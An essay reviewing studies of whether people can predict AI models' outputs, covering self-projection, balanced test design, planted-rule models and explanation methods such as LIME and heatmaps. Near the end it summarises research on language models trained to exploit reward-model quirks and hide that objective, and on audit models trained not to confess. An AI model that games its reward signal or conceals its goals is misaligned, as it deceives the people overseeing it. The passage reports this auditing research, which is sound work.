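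The estimates of *r* depend on which AI people were predicting. With some of the other models that He and colleagues tried, a few of the average predictions were closer to the AI's choice than to people's. The estimates of *ρ* don't depend on the AI in this way, because all participants were predicting the same number, so differences between their predictions can't reflect differences in what the AI did. Replacing GPT-4o with another model would change which predictions were right but not the slope between choices and predictions. This matters because GPT-4o is now an old model. The slope could still change if people came to think differently about AI. The reasoning would also fail for an assistant that adapts to each user, because a generous user might then be right to expect a generous assistant.

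In September 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted other people's choices instead of the AI's. Self-projection was about as strong in both experiments, with the slope for AI averaging 0.87 times the slope for people. But the average predictions were much more accurate for people. For the 100-token problem, participants predicted that others would give away 24 tokens, and the true average was 20. Expecting the target to behave like a typical person causes little error when the target is a group of people.

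The similar slopes also suggest another reading of *ρ*. The formula assumes that participants know what people choose on average, which they probably don't. A generous person may use her own choice to guess what a typical person would do, and then expect the AI to do the same. Her prediction would follow her own choice even if she saw no special resemblance between herself and the AI. To test this, a study could tell some participants the average human choice before they predict the AI's. If the slope disappeared for them, people would have been using their own choices only to estimate what others choose.

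Experience with AI made little difference to how much people projected. People who used it at least two days a week projected slightly less than others, but the difference was well within the margin of error. People who paid for it projected about as much as those who didn't, and neither group predicted more accurately. Those who had ever used a text chatbot projected slightly more than those who hadn't. Oddly, participants who agreed that AI makes decisions similar to humans' had prediction errors about 8% smaller than the rest. So asking people whether they think AI resembles humans is a poor way to judge how well they can predict it.

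### Expecting a model to struggle where people do

People can also project their sense of what is difficult onto a model. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, and measured a problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly and people 67%, but whether ChatGPT solved a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find harder, though their estimates of its chances fell only about half as steeply with difficulty as their estimates for a person (slopes of −0.32 and −0.65). Seeing ChatGPT fail a single problem also lowered their expectations more when the problem was one that people find easy.

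In a second experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI, and saw the result each time. The best policy was to use the AI only for problems that people found hard. Some participants worked with an AI that had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. Others worked with one that the researchers described neutrally as a black box. At the end, 34% of the participants with the chatbot-like AI chose the AI for every problem, compared with 15% of those with the black box. The experiment did not measure what people thought the AI would answer, so it is only indirect evidence about simulation tests. Still, a designer who calls the target model a "robot" or gives it a name may encourage projection.

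Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar effect outside the laboratory, with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed parents real answers that missed the question. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install it is as useless as one about baby food, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. Of the parents who saw the less human mistakes, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human ones.

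Vafa and colleagues studied such inferences on a larger scale. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had done on another question, and asked again. The researchers collected 18,972 responses across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict them with some success.

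The researchers then used that small model to estimate how well people's expectations would fit eight language models. Expectations fitted GPT-4 best for a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong, but worst for a user who insists on 99% confidence, because a few good answers made GPT-4 look more dependable than it was. In a smaller comparison, on chemistry questions and logic puzzles, participants did not know whether each answer came from a person or a language model. Their expectations matched people's later performance better than language models'.

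All of these participants predicted whether a model would be right, whereas a simulation test requires predicting what it will say. Someone can correctly predict that a model will be wrong without knowing which answer it will give, since there are usually several wrong answers. The language models in both studies are also long out of date, and current models may fail in places more or less like those where people fail. People may keep reasoning from human abilities even after any particular mismatch disappears. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* found that people expect an AI's different abilities to go together, and keep expecting this after seeing evidence to the contrary.

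### Predicting what a chatbot will do

People who set up their own chatbot have to predict how it will behave from the written instructions they give it, called a system prompt. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, had 80 people write a system prompt for a chatbot that would give emotional support, and then rate how strongly it would show traits such as empathy and honesty. Their average ratings were off for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They overestimated how empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny the chatbot would be, and underestimated how sycophantic and serious it would be. Yet ratings and measurements were correlated for all 15 traits, so people could tell to some extent which prompts would produce more empathy, for example.

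The study can't show that this is projection, because the researchers did not ask participants how they themselves would comfort someone. People who have just written instructions for a kind and honest chatbot may expect the instructions to work. The researchers also measured the model's internal activity after it had processed the system prompt, rather than its behaviour, and converted the measurements to a scale that may not line up with people's ratings. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion could have made the ratings look more extreme than they were.

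In Hong and Roth's study, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanations. With the explanations, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. On questions that reversed something the original question had taken for granted, people were right only 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them. Guessing would have done better, so participants must have shared some wrong expectation about GPT-4's answers. An obvious possibility is that they expected it to answer as they would, though a common misconception about GPT-4 would have the same effect.

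### When projecting is a sensible guess

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that projection can result from limited information and is not just a bias. Someone facing an unfamiliar system falls back on what she knows about predicting people. In a test with two labels, if she thinks the model agrees with her on more than half the items but can't tell which ones, she should predict her own answer every time. If they agree on 85% of the items and she allows for disagreement by predicting the other label on a random 15%, her expected score drops from 85% to 74.5% (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15).

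When there are more labels, it is easier for a person to justify assuming that a model answers as she would, because her own answer only has to be likelier than any other single label. In a test with a thousand categories, a person who agrees with a classifier on 30% of photographs may still have no better guess than her own answer.

The control group in the experiment by Yang and colleagues behaved reasonably by this standard. A robot that "sometimes makes mistakes" sounds like one that is usually right, and the group saw nothing during the test to suggest otherwise. The high share of errors helps detect projection, but it also makes a sensible guess look foolish.

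A participant should stop projecting her own answers onto the model when she has reason to think it will disagree with her. The reason may concern a single item, as when a saliency map shows the classifier focusing on the weathervane on a barn, or it may come from the model's record. Suppose she starts out treating every agreement rate as equally likely, and the model then disagrees with her on seven of ten items. By Laplace's rule, she should now estimate the agreement rate at (3 + 1)/(10 + 2), or one in three. If the test has two labels, she should then predict the label she would not choose herself.

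The assumption that a model chooses as they would is harder to defend for the economic choices. GPT-4o's average choice is the same whoever is predicting it, so if someone already knows what people typically choose, how her own choice differs from the average doesn't help her predict the model's. If she doesn't know, her own choice is one piece of evidence about what other people choose, but that helps her predict GPT-4o only if it chooses roughly as people do. In the 100-token problem, even a perfect estimate of the average person's gift would have been 22 tokens too low as a prediction of GPT-4o's.

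A guess that is good enough for a test may be too risky to act on. A participant usually loses no more from a wrong prediction than she gains from a right one, so she should predict that the model will answer as she would whenever the two agree more than half the time. In the framework that Vafa and colleagues use, a user for whom a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good should rely on a model only when she is at least 95% sure that it is right. If her only reason for trusting the model is that it agrees with her 85% of the time, she should predict her own answer in the test but do the task herself.

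## Choosing test items: balancing what the model gets right and wrong

Projection produces high scores because the model and the participant are both usually right. The simplest remedy is to choose test items so that the model is wrong on half of them. Someone who always predicts the correct label matches the model only when the model is right, so on an ordinary sample of items her score equals the model's accuracy. On the balanced set she scores 50%, which is what random guessing would score on average in a task with two labels.

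A test with equal numbers of right and wrong model answers can still leave a shortcut if the model makes mostly one kind of error. Suppose a sentiment classifier's only errors are negative reviews that it calls positive. A balanced test might have 50 of these errors and 50 correctly labeled reviews, half positive and half negative. The classifier calls 75 of these 100 reviews positive, so someone predicting its answers can score 75% by always saying "positive". To prevent this, researchers can use equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Always saying "positive" then scores only 50%.

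### The test by Hase and Bansal

Hase and Bansal set the standard for this design. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 responses. Some predicted a classifier's labels for film reviews. Others saw records of individual people and predicted whether a second classifier would put each person's income above $50,000. The classifiers were 80.9% and 83.5% accurate, so on unbalanced items a participant who always predicted the true label would have scored about the same.

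In the forward tests, students studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation: LIME; Anchor, which gives a rule under which the output rarely changes; Prototype, which shows a similar case from the training data; Decision Boundary, which shows a series of edits, the last of which changes the output; or Composite, which combines the other four.

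Before seeing explanations, students scored 62.7% on film reviews and 70.7% on income records across the forward and counterfactual tests combined. The table shows how many percentage points the explanations added, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
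| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

The only clear gain is LIME's 11.25 points on income records, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20. Even this gain could be due to chance, because ten independent comparisons would produce a result this far from zero about 13% of the time if no explanation had any effect. The intervals for the other comparisons are so wide that the study would probably have missed a real gain of five points.

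Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between the two rounds to the explanations. But by the second round of a forward test, students had also studied the examples twice. A group that studied them twice without explanations would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice.

### Errors that the participant shares

In the forward tests, students scored 69.7% before seeing any explanations, almost 20 points more than they would have scored by always predicting the correct label. They may have learned something from the 16 examples. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), which balanced image classifiers' right and wrong outputs in its own tests, makes the stronger claim that any score above 50% "reflects a certain understanding of the rules used by the model". A thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), uses the same format of five explained training images and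 seven unexplained test images, so the claim still matters for interpreting such scores.

The claim is wrong if participants tend to make the same mistakes as the model. Let *e*₁ be the share of items that a participant misjudges among those the model gets right, and *e*₂ the share she misjudges among those it gets wrong. On a balanced test with two labels,

own-answer baseline = 50% + (*e*₂ − *e*₁) / 2

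The baseline is 50% only if she errs equally often on the items the model gets right and the items it gets wrong. Items that are hard for a model are often hard for people, so *e*₂, her error rate on the items the model gets wrong, will usually be larger. If she misjudges 10% of the items the model gets right and half of those it gets wrong, she will score 70% by projection alone, about what the students scored.

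The problem may be worse for income records. If a well-educated manager earns less than $50,000, the classifier and the participant will probably both guess that he earns more, since nothing in his record suggests otherwise. Balancing by correctness fills half the test with model errors, and many of them may be people like him, whose misclassification a participant can predict by projecting. This could partly explain why students did better on income records than on reviews, although it may also be easier to learn from examples how a classifier uses a few facts about a person.

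Balancing can even raise the baseline. In the earlier example of a participant who misses every item the model misses, the agreement rate was 95% on an ordinary sample and would be 97% on a balanced test.

### Telling participants about the balance

Hase and Bansal used a screening test to check that students understood that the model got half the items right and half wrong. This seems fairer than letting people assume that the model is usually right, as Yang and colleagues did with their image classifier, because participants who know about the balance have no general reason to project their own answers onto the model. But knowing about it also gives them a reason to look for items that a model might get wrong.

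Suppose that 70% of the reviews a classifier gets wrong look tricky, and 30% of the reviews it gets right do too. A participant who reads every review correctly could predict the correct label for straightforward reviews and the wrong label for tricky ones. She would score 70% on a balanced test while knowing only what makes a review hard. If the classifier is 81% accurate, only about 35% of the tricky reviews in an ordinary sample would be errors, so she would do better there to predict the correct label every time.

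Researchers can measure this effect by telling an extra group about the balance without showing them any of the model's outputs or explanations. Whatever that group scores above 50% comes from shared mistakes or a general sense of difficulty. Only a higher score than that group's is evidence that other participants learned something about this particular model.

### Edited inputs

In the counterfactual tests, where students also saw the original input's correct label, Hase and Bansal balanced the edits by whether the classifier's output changed. According to their appendix, they generated 10,000 random edits of each input and picked one at random from those that produced the output they needed. Nobody labeled the edited texts, so Hase and Bansal did not select them by whether the classifier was right.

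With this balance, a student scores 50% by always predicting that the output will stay the same, or by always predicting the correct label of the original. But a student can also project, meaning that she reads the edited text and predicts her own answer to it, and the procedure doesn't hold that strategy to 50%. When one review was edited from "rich with human events" to "vibrant with devoid events", the classifier's output changed from positive to negative. A reader who finds "devoid" negative could predict this by projecting. Many evidently did not, since only seven of 13 responses were right even with explanations. For the edited review "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", projecting would mislead most readers, because the classifier still calls it positive. To find the baseline for projecting, a researcher would have to ask people for their own reading of every edited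 text.

This uncertainty affects the other significant result, a gain of 9.5 points (± 8.6) from Prototype explanations across the counterfactual tests. Students could read the edited texts in both rounds, so their own readings alone can't explain the gain. But the explanations could have raised scores by making students rely more on those readings, if the readings matched the classifier's outputs often enough.

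Hong and Roth do not report balancing their follow-up questions, and their results varied with how they produced those questions. Without explanations, people correctly predicted GPT-4's answers 82% of the time when the follow-up only changed a word such as "all" to "some". Many reasoned that GPT-4 would give the same answer to a nearly identical question, a strategy that would score 50% if half the answers changed. Explanations improved predictions by an average of about zero points across three sets of questions that language models wrote freely, and by four points across four sets that varied the original question in a prescribed way. Each set had only 100 questions, so this difference may be due to chance.

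### Weighting scores to match ordinary use

Balancing also changes what a score says about practice, where a model may be right far more than half the time. If the model's accuracy is *p*, a researcher can estimate the score on an ordinary sample by reweighting:

score in use = *p* × score on correct outputs + (1 − *p*) × score on errors

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) reports the results needed for this calculation. Crowdworkers guessed a neural network's labels for film reviews, and for newsgroup posts about Christianity or atheism, with 10 or 20 words of each text highlighted. Nguyen sampled up to 50 texts for each of the four outcomes that Hase and Bansal used two years later, but there were too few classifier errors to fill the quotas. The film-review classifier was 83.2% accurate on 370 test reviews, which leaves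 62 errors, and the study seems to have used them all. Texts the classifier got wrong made up 38% of the judgements on reviews and 31% of those on posts, so always guessing the correct label would have matched the classifier's label 62% and 69% of the time.

For the newsgroup posts, the table compares ten words highlighted at random with ten chosen by word omission, a method that deletes each word in turn and measures how much the classifier's confidence falls.

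| Posts | Random words | Word omission | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier correct | 66.0% | 72.6% | +6.6 |
| Classifier wrong | 50.9% | 74.1% | +23.2 |
| Weighted equally | 58.5% | 73.4% | +14.9 |
| Weighted by the classifier's accuracy (93.9%) | 65.1% | 72.7% | +7.6 |

The same data therefore support a benefit of 15 points or 8, depending on the weights. Nguyen calls the model's errors the most revealing cases because workers can't rely on their intuition there.

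The weights given to errors and correct outputs can also determine whether an explanation helps overall. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the full explanation raised people's prediction accuracy by 11.5 points on items the classifier got wrong and lowered it by 6.4 points on items it got right. If those effects stayed the same with a smaller share of errors, the explanation would reduce people's overall accuracy for any classifier that is right more than 64% of the time.

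Reweighting is useful for estimating how well people will predict a model in ordinary use. The reweighted score is a poor measure of understanding, because people can again score high by always predicting that the model will give the correct label. Reweighting also can't correct for any change in how people predict when they see more errors than usual.

Weighting the test items also doesn't help when the explanation gives away the output. Nguyen found that a classifier had called a disappointed review positive because of words such as "funniest" and "hilarious". A worker who looks only at those words will guess the classifier's output correctly. When random words were highlighted in film reviews, workers guessed the model's output for 57% of the reviews it classified correctly and 47% of those it got wrong. This gap is much smaller than one would expect if they had read the reviews and assumed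 the model agreed with them. González and colleagues argue that the workers, who had no training phase, probably relied entirely on their prior beliefs. If so, they seem to have applied those beliefs mainly to the highlighted words.

Errors become scarcer as models improve, and some of the apparent errors that remain may be mistakes in the dataset's labels. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of items with two possible labels, and the dataset's labels are wrong on a different 2%. About half of the model's apparent errors will then be labelling mistakes, and a participant who judges every item correctly will agree with the model on those. If the test is split evenly between the model's apparent errors and its apparent correct answers, her baseline will be 75% instead of 50%.

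### Using participants' own answers

Scoring agreement and disagreement items separately requires participants' own answers but not correct labels. It works with any mix of items, and readers can weight the two scores as they like, but an ordinary sample contains few disagreement items. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), participants classified the texts themselves before predicting the model's labels, which provides the answers needed. But the study used 20 texts per dataset, chosen so that the model was right on 80% to 90% of them. A participant who classified every text correctly would have had only two to four disagreement items.

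A more thorough method is to give each participant equal numbers of items where her own answer matches the model's and items where it differs. Her baseline is then 50%, even if she shares many of the model's mistakes. But someone who agrees with the model on 85% of items would have to answer about 133 of them to produce 20 disagreements. Participants would also see different items, which makes their scores harder to compare.

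Careless answers can inflate the score of a participant who simply assumes the model shares her answers. Suppose her true answers match the model's on 90% of two-label items, but she clicks the wrong label 5% of the time. About a third of her recorded disagreements will be slips. If she then predicts that the model will give her true answers, and makes no slips, she will score 66% on a test designed to give her 50%. Asking for every answer twice and keeping only the items she answers consistently would lower her score to 51%.

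For most studies, the best compromise seems to be asking a pilot group for their own answers and choosing items on which people disagree with the model about half the time. All participants then see the same items, but the researcher still records each participant's own answers and reports the two kinds of item separately.

### Random samples and recent practice

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) chose their test items at random. In one task, people predicted whether a model would correctly answer questions about photographs. Always saying yes would have scored 58.3%, and people with no practice scored 62.7%. The test was close to balanced only because the model was often wrong. If a model is right 95% of the time, always saying yes on random items would score 95%.

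In another task, people had to predict the model's exact answer. The researchers paired questions with random photographs, and an earlier study had found that about 79% of such pairs make no sense, such as a question about the colour of an umbrella that isn't in the photograph. Participants have no real answer of their own to project onto the model in these cases, but they can still learn how it tends to answer. Giving the model's most common answer to each question would have scored 31.4%. People without practice scored 21.3%, but those who saw the model's answers to 50 practice items scored 51.1%, so they had learned more than its most common answers. None of the three kinds of explanation produced a significant further gain.

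*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) also uses a task for which people are unlikely to have their own answers. Participants predict whether an AI will label a plotted time series "Class A" or "Class B".

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, compared explanations from four systems that identify birds in photographs. For each photograph, the 33 participants saw evidence for four possible species and picked the explanation they thought belonged to the true species. The researchers measured simulatability as how often these choices matched the model's prediction, right or wrong. Their own system scored highest, at 51.5%, and they suggest that its explanations make the model's decisions easier to anticipate.

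But participants were trying to identify the bird, not predict the model, so this was not a simulation test. The published percentages imply that the model was wrong on 50 of the 99 trials with this system, although it is 91.9% accurate on ordinary test photographs. Even with this balance, a bird expert who always picked the true species would have scored 49.5% on simulatability, about twice the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

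The participants, who were not experts, picked the true species on 28 of the 49 trials that the model got right, so the other 23 of their 51 matches must have come from trials that it got wrong. On those 23 trials, they made the same misidentification as the model, and the researchers counted this as successful simulation. An explanation that made the model's mistakes more convincing would therefore raise the score. Tomczyk and colleagues separately asked participants to judge whether the model was right. When its correct and incorrect predictions were given equal weight, participants were 53.4% accurate with the researchers' system and 64.6% accurate with ordinary heatmaps.

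## Choosing the model: planted rules, low accuracy and misleading inputs

Even on a balanced test, participants can correctly predict the errors they share with the model by projecting their own answers onto it. A stronger remedy is to give participants a target model whose outputs differ from what people expect.

Researchers have used three methods to make a model's answers differ from people's own. They can plant a rule, for example by training an image classifier to call any dog in snow a wolf. They can use a model that is bad at its task. Or they can change a good model's inputs in ways that mislead it but not people.

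Planted rules, low accuracy and misleading inputs all produce disagreement items, but they don't all give participants something to learn. Anyone who works out a planted rule can predict the model's output on new inputs, and researchers know exactly which rule participants should have found. An inaccurate model's errors may have no learnable pattern, in which case researchers can infer little about the explanation from a low score. With misleading inputs, researchers know roughly why the model goes wrong, but they have to check which inputs changed its output.

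### Belief bias

González and colleagues used all three in a pair of experiments on belief bias, people's tendency to judge a statement by their prior beliefs instead of by its logic. For example, the argument "All birds are animals, and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" is valid, because the conclusion would follow if the premises were true. The same argument about cats is also valid, but people reject the one about birds more often because they know that birds fly.

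González and colleagues expected the same habit to affect simulation tests, especially online. Earlier research had found that people rely more on their beliefs under time pressure, and crowdworkers earn more per hour if they hurry. But the comparison with syllogisms is loose, because projecting can be a sensible guess, while rejecting a valid argument is always a mistake.

### A model that picks out the question's last word

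The target models were all versions of BERT, an early language model, and answered questions about short Wikipedia passages by selecting words from the passage. The researchers trained one normally, on a standard set of questions. They trained another to always select the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. For example, one question asks when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded. The passage gives the 9th century, but a model that follows the planted rule will answer "recorded".

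The 123 participants each predicted one model's answers to 35 questions. Some saw only the question and the passage. Others also saw highlights on the words that most affected the model's answer, according to one of two methods. Plain gradients measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each word. Integrated gradients add up these sensitivities along a path from a neutral reference input to the actual text. After each prediction, participants saw the model's real answer. The researchers discarded each participant's first 15 predictions as training, because accuracy with highlights rose at about that point.

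In each cell below, the first figure is how often predictions matched the model's answer, and the second is how often they matched the true answer.

| Model and passages | No highlights | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted rule, original passages | 16% / 48% | 58% / 22% | 69% / 6% |
| Normal, original passages | 45% / 46% | 84% / 88% | 79% / 81% |
| Planted rule, distractors added | 12% / 34% | 63% / 18% | 72% / 15% |
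| Normal, distractors added | 38% / 48% | 52% / 35% | 49% / 60% |

Without highlights, people predicted the planted-rule model's answer only 16% of the time and gave the true answer 48% of the time. Few of them can have found the rule, even though they had already seen the model's answers to at least 15 questions. They may still have noticed that the model was usually wrong, but a passage contains many possible answers, and knowing that the model is usually wrong isn't enough to predict which one it will give.

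The planted rule makes the benefit of highlights much easier to see. The normal model was right on about 75% of the questions, so a perfect reader who always projected would have scored about 75%, not far below the 84% and 79% that people scored with highlights. The planted-rule model was right on only about 15%, so the scores of 58% and 69% are far higher than projection could produce.

Integrated gradients did better than the other highlighting method on the normal model (84% versus 79%) but worse on the planted-rule model (58% versus 69%). González and colleagues conclude that a researcher who tests only a normal model may recommend the wrong method.

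### How well the reversal holds up

The experiment had 12 conditions, so each had only about ten people. People probably either find a rule like this one or miss it almost entirely, so one more person finding it could raise a group's score by almost ten points. The researchers' significance tests averaged over people for each question, so they don't account for this variation between people. The five-point difference on the normal model is weak evidence in any case, because with roughly 200 responses per condition, its standard error would be about four points even if every response were independent.

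The reversal also depends on discarding the first 15 items. When the researchers kept them, plain gradients did better in all four rows of the table, including on the normal model with original passages (82% versus 71%). The results are better evidence that people learn more slowly from integrated gradients than that the ranking reverses. On the planted-rule model with original passages, discarding the early items raised the score for integrated gradients from 34% to 58%, but raised the score for plain gradients only from 64% to 69%.

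A more basic problem is that participants could see the highlights while they were predicting. People who saw the normal model's highlights gave the true answer 88% of the time, compared with 46% for people who saw no highlights. The highlights probably pointed to the answer, since they can't have made people much better readers. On the planted-rule model, they may have pointed to "recorded" in the same way. A participant could then have scored well by picking a highlighted word, without noticing that it was the last word of the question.

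The 46% also shows that the true answer is a poor substitute for participants' own answers. People either misread many passages or selected the wrong text, and the researchers had to judge by hand which selections counted as correct. The researchers didn't ask participants to answer the questions themselves, so the study can't show how often they projected their own answers onto the model.

González and colleagues deliberately left the highlights visible during the test. Hase and Bansal had hidden explanations at that stage, which González and colleagues argue makes the task too hard to learn. They doubt that researchers can show people enough examples unless the model is so good that predicting it is easy, and they expect people who can't learn the task to rely on their own beliefs instead. They also object that participants would train with explanations but be tested without them. To limit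 how much the highlights revealed, they showed only the ten highest-scoring words for the start of the answer and the ten highest-scoring for the end.

Their argument about difficulty is a good one for ordinary models, but researchers can make a planted rule as simple as they like. The mismatch between training and test seems less serious, because it also exists in practice. These explanations are calculated from an output, so someone who needs to know in advance what a model will do has no explanation to look at.

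A study could also do both, by leaving the highlights on for most of the test and removing them for the last ten questions. Participants who had learned the last-word rule could still apply it, because it requires only the question and the passage, but those who had been copying highlighted words could no longer rely on them.

### Sentences that mislead the model

The distractors in the experiment were extra sentences of a kind known to fool reading models but not people. Suppose a passage says when a bridge in Paris opened, and the researchers add a sentence about when a bridge in Lyon opened. A person who reads carefully will still give the right date when asked about the Paris bridge.

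Distractors leave the model unchanged, so any result is about a model that somebody might actually use. But here they didn't cause enough wrong answers. They lowered the normal model's F1 score, which measures how well its answers overlap with the true ones, from 0.79 to 0.66. The model was still right on most questions, so a perfect reader who always expected it to give their own answer would probably have beaten the 52% and 49% that participants scored with highlights.

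A better test would mix questions on which the distractor changed the model's answer with an equal number on which it didn't. Researchers can also show one group the original passage and another group the same passage with the distractor. Careful readers should give the same answer to both versions, so if the groups' predictions of the model's answer differ in the right direction, people have learned something about what misleads it.

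### Snow in the background

The best-known planted rule comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

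They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with them. The number of students who mentioned snow or the background as something the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25. The number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three.

The explanations probably helped, although no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without them. But the students never predicted the classifier's outputs. That would have been a poor test, because the classifier was right on eight of the ten photographs, so a student who had never noticed the snow could have scored 80% by naming the animal.

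Trust is also an unreliable measure of whether people have found a planted rule. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), participants rated whether a dog-breed classifier was ready to sell. When the researchers had made the classifier rely on backgrounds, the ratings varied widely, even though the explanations reflected this reliance. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in pilot studies called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

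*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* turned the husky and wolf case into a simulation test. In each of three sessions, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new ones. The classifier got half the photographs wrong. Six groups saw different kinds of heatmap while they studied, and nobody saw heatmaps during the test. Participants could look back at the five examples, so they didn't have to remember them.

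Another group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the photograph but were unrelated to the classifier. This group served as a control, because if heatmaps simply made people pay more attention, unrelated ones would help too.

The researchers ran the same test on a classifier that nobody had tampered with, using photographs of red foxes and kit foxes. The classifier often confused the two, so they could again include items it got wrong as half of the test. The table gives accuracy in the final session. Each group had about 30 people.

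| What participants studied | Husky or wolf (planted bias) | Red fox or kit fox (ordinary errors) |
|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62.9% | 58.8% |
| Unrelated heatmap | 61.4% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 54.1% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 55.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 61.4% |
| Saliency | 73.3% | 58.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 58.3% |
| Gradient × input | 67.9% | 62.6% |

On huskies and wolves, participants scored significantly higher over the three sessions with Grad-CAM, Occlusion or SmoothGrad than with no heatmap. As a rough guide, if everyone either applied the snow rule perfectly or always named the right animal, the Grad-CAM group's score of 84% would mean that about two-thirds of the group had found the rule, compared with about a quarter of the group without heatmaps.

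The experiment also weakens the argument that explanations should stay visible during the test. These participants had only 15 examples and no heatmaps during the test, and many still seem to have learned what the classifier was doing.

### Errors without a pattern

None of the heatmaps helped significantly with the foxes. The researchers argue that this is because heatmaps show which parts of an image the classifier uses, but not what it detects there. If a map highlights a fox's ears, the participant still doesn't know whether long ears or pointed ears count towards "kit fox". The researchers also found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation.

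But 15 photographs may also have been too few to reveal a pattern, or there may have been no simple pattern to find. The experiment can't settle this because nobody knows what rule, if any, would predict the classifier's errors. Researchers could instead plant a rule, for example by training a fox classifier to go by the shape of the ears. If people still learned nothing from heatmaps, the lack of a pattern could not be the reason.

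The problem is clearest when the model's errors are random. A classifier with two labels might give the right one 70% of the time and err unpredictably on the rest. Nobody who has only studied its past outputs can expect to score above 70%, and a participant who knows the task can reach 70% by predicting that the model will give their own answers. Low accuracy creates many disagreement items here, but studying the model can't help anyone get them right.

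Low accuracy can itself create a shortcut. If a classifier with two labels is right only 30% of the time, a participant who knows the task perfectly can predict its output correctly 70% of the time by always choosing the wrong label.

An inaccurate model is more useful for testing whether people can tell a good model from a worse one. In their second experiment, González and colleagues showed 48 people highlights from two models side by side and asked which model would perform better. When people compared the normal model with the planted-rule model, they were right 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients, and the difference was not significant. When they compared the normal model with a smaller one whose F1 score was about 20 points lower, they were right 52% of the time with integrated gradients and 85% with plain gradients.

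Participants' comments suggest that they looked for the model whose highlights resembled what they would have marked themselves. In the harder comparison, about half the comments on integrated gradients complained that irrelevant words were highlighted, compared with about 15% for plain gradients. This way of choosing works well when the other model is doing something absurd, but less well when both models are roughly sensible, and it would fail if the better model's highlights looked stranger. González and colleagues leave open whether integrated gradients is the more faithful method. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because there were only about a dozen people for each combination of method and models.

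### Language models with hidden quirks

Researchers now often plant behaviours in language models through extra training. They call the results "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. Most studies of these models ask people or AI systems to discover the hidden behaviour, which is a different task from predicting the model's outputs.

The model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) is a good example. The researchers taught it that the systems used to score AI responses have 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. Of the four teams that investigated, the three with access to the model and its training data found the hidden objective, but the team that could only talk to the model did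 not. According to Anthropic's summary, *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models for similar investigations, which have 14 hidden behaviours between them and were all trained not to confess. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) describes a similar test for image classifiers, with 12 planted triggers for people to find.

An investigator who can find a model's quirk can't necessarily predict its outputs, and vice versa. She might learn that a model tends to add chocolate to recipes without being able to say which recipes will contain it. She might also predict its answers to ordinary questions very well, by assuming it would answer as she would, and never notice this tendency.

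Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) test prediction in *Pando*, but the predictor is another language model instead of a person. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a randomly drawn rule that used between one and four of the facts. The predictor saw ten decisions, worked out a rule and applied it to 90 new cases.

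Some of the models gave truthful reasons for their decisions, some gave none, and some gave reasons based on entirely different facts. When the reasons were truthful, reading them was at least as useful as any tool for examining the model's internals. When reasons were missing or misleading, tools based on gradients raised accuracy by three to five percentage points, and the other tools did not reliably help.

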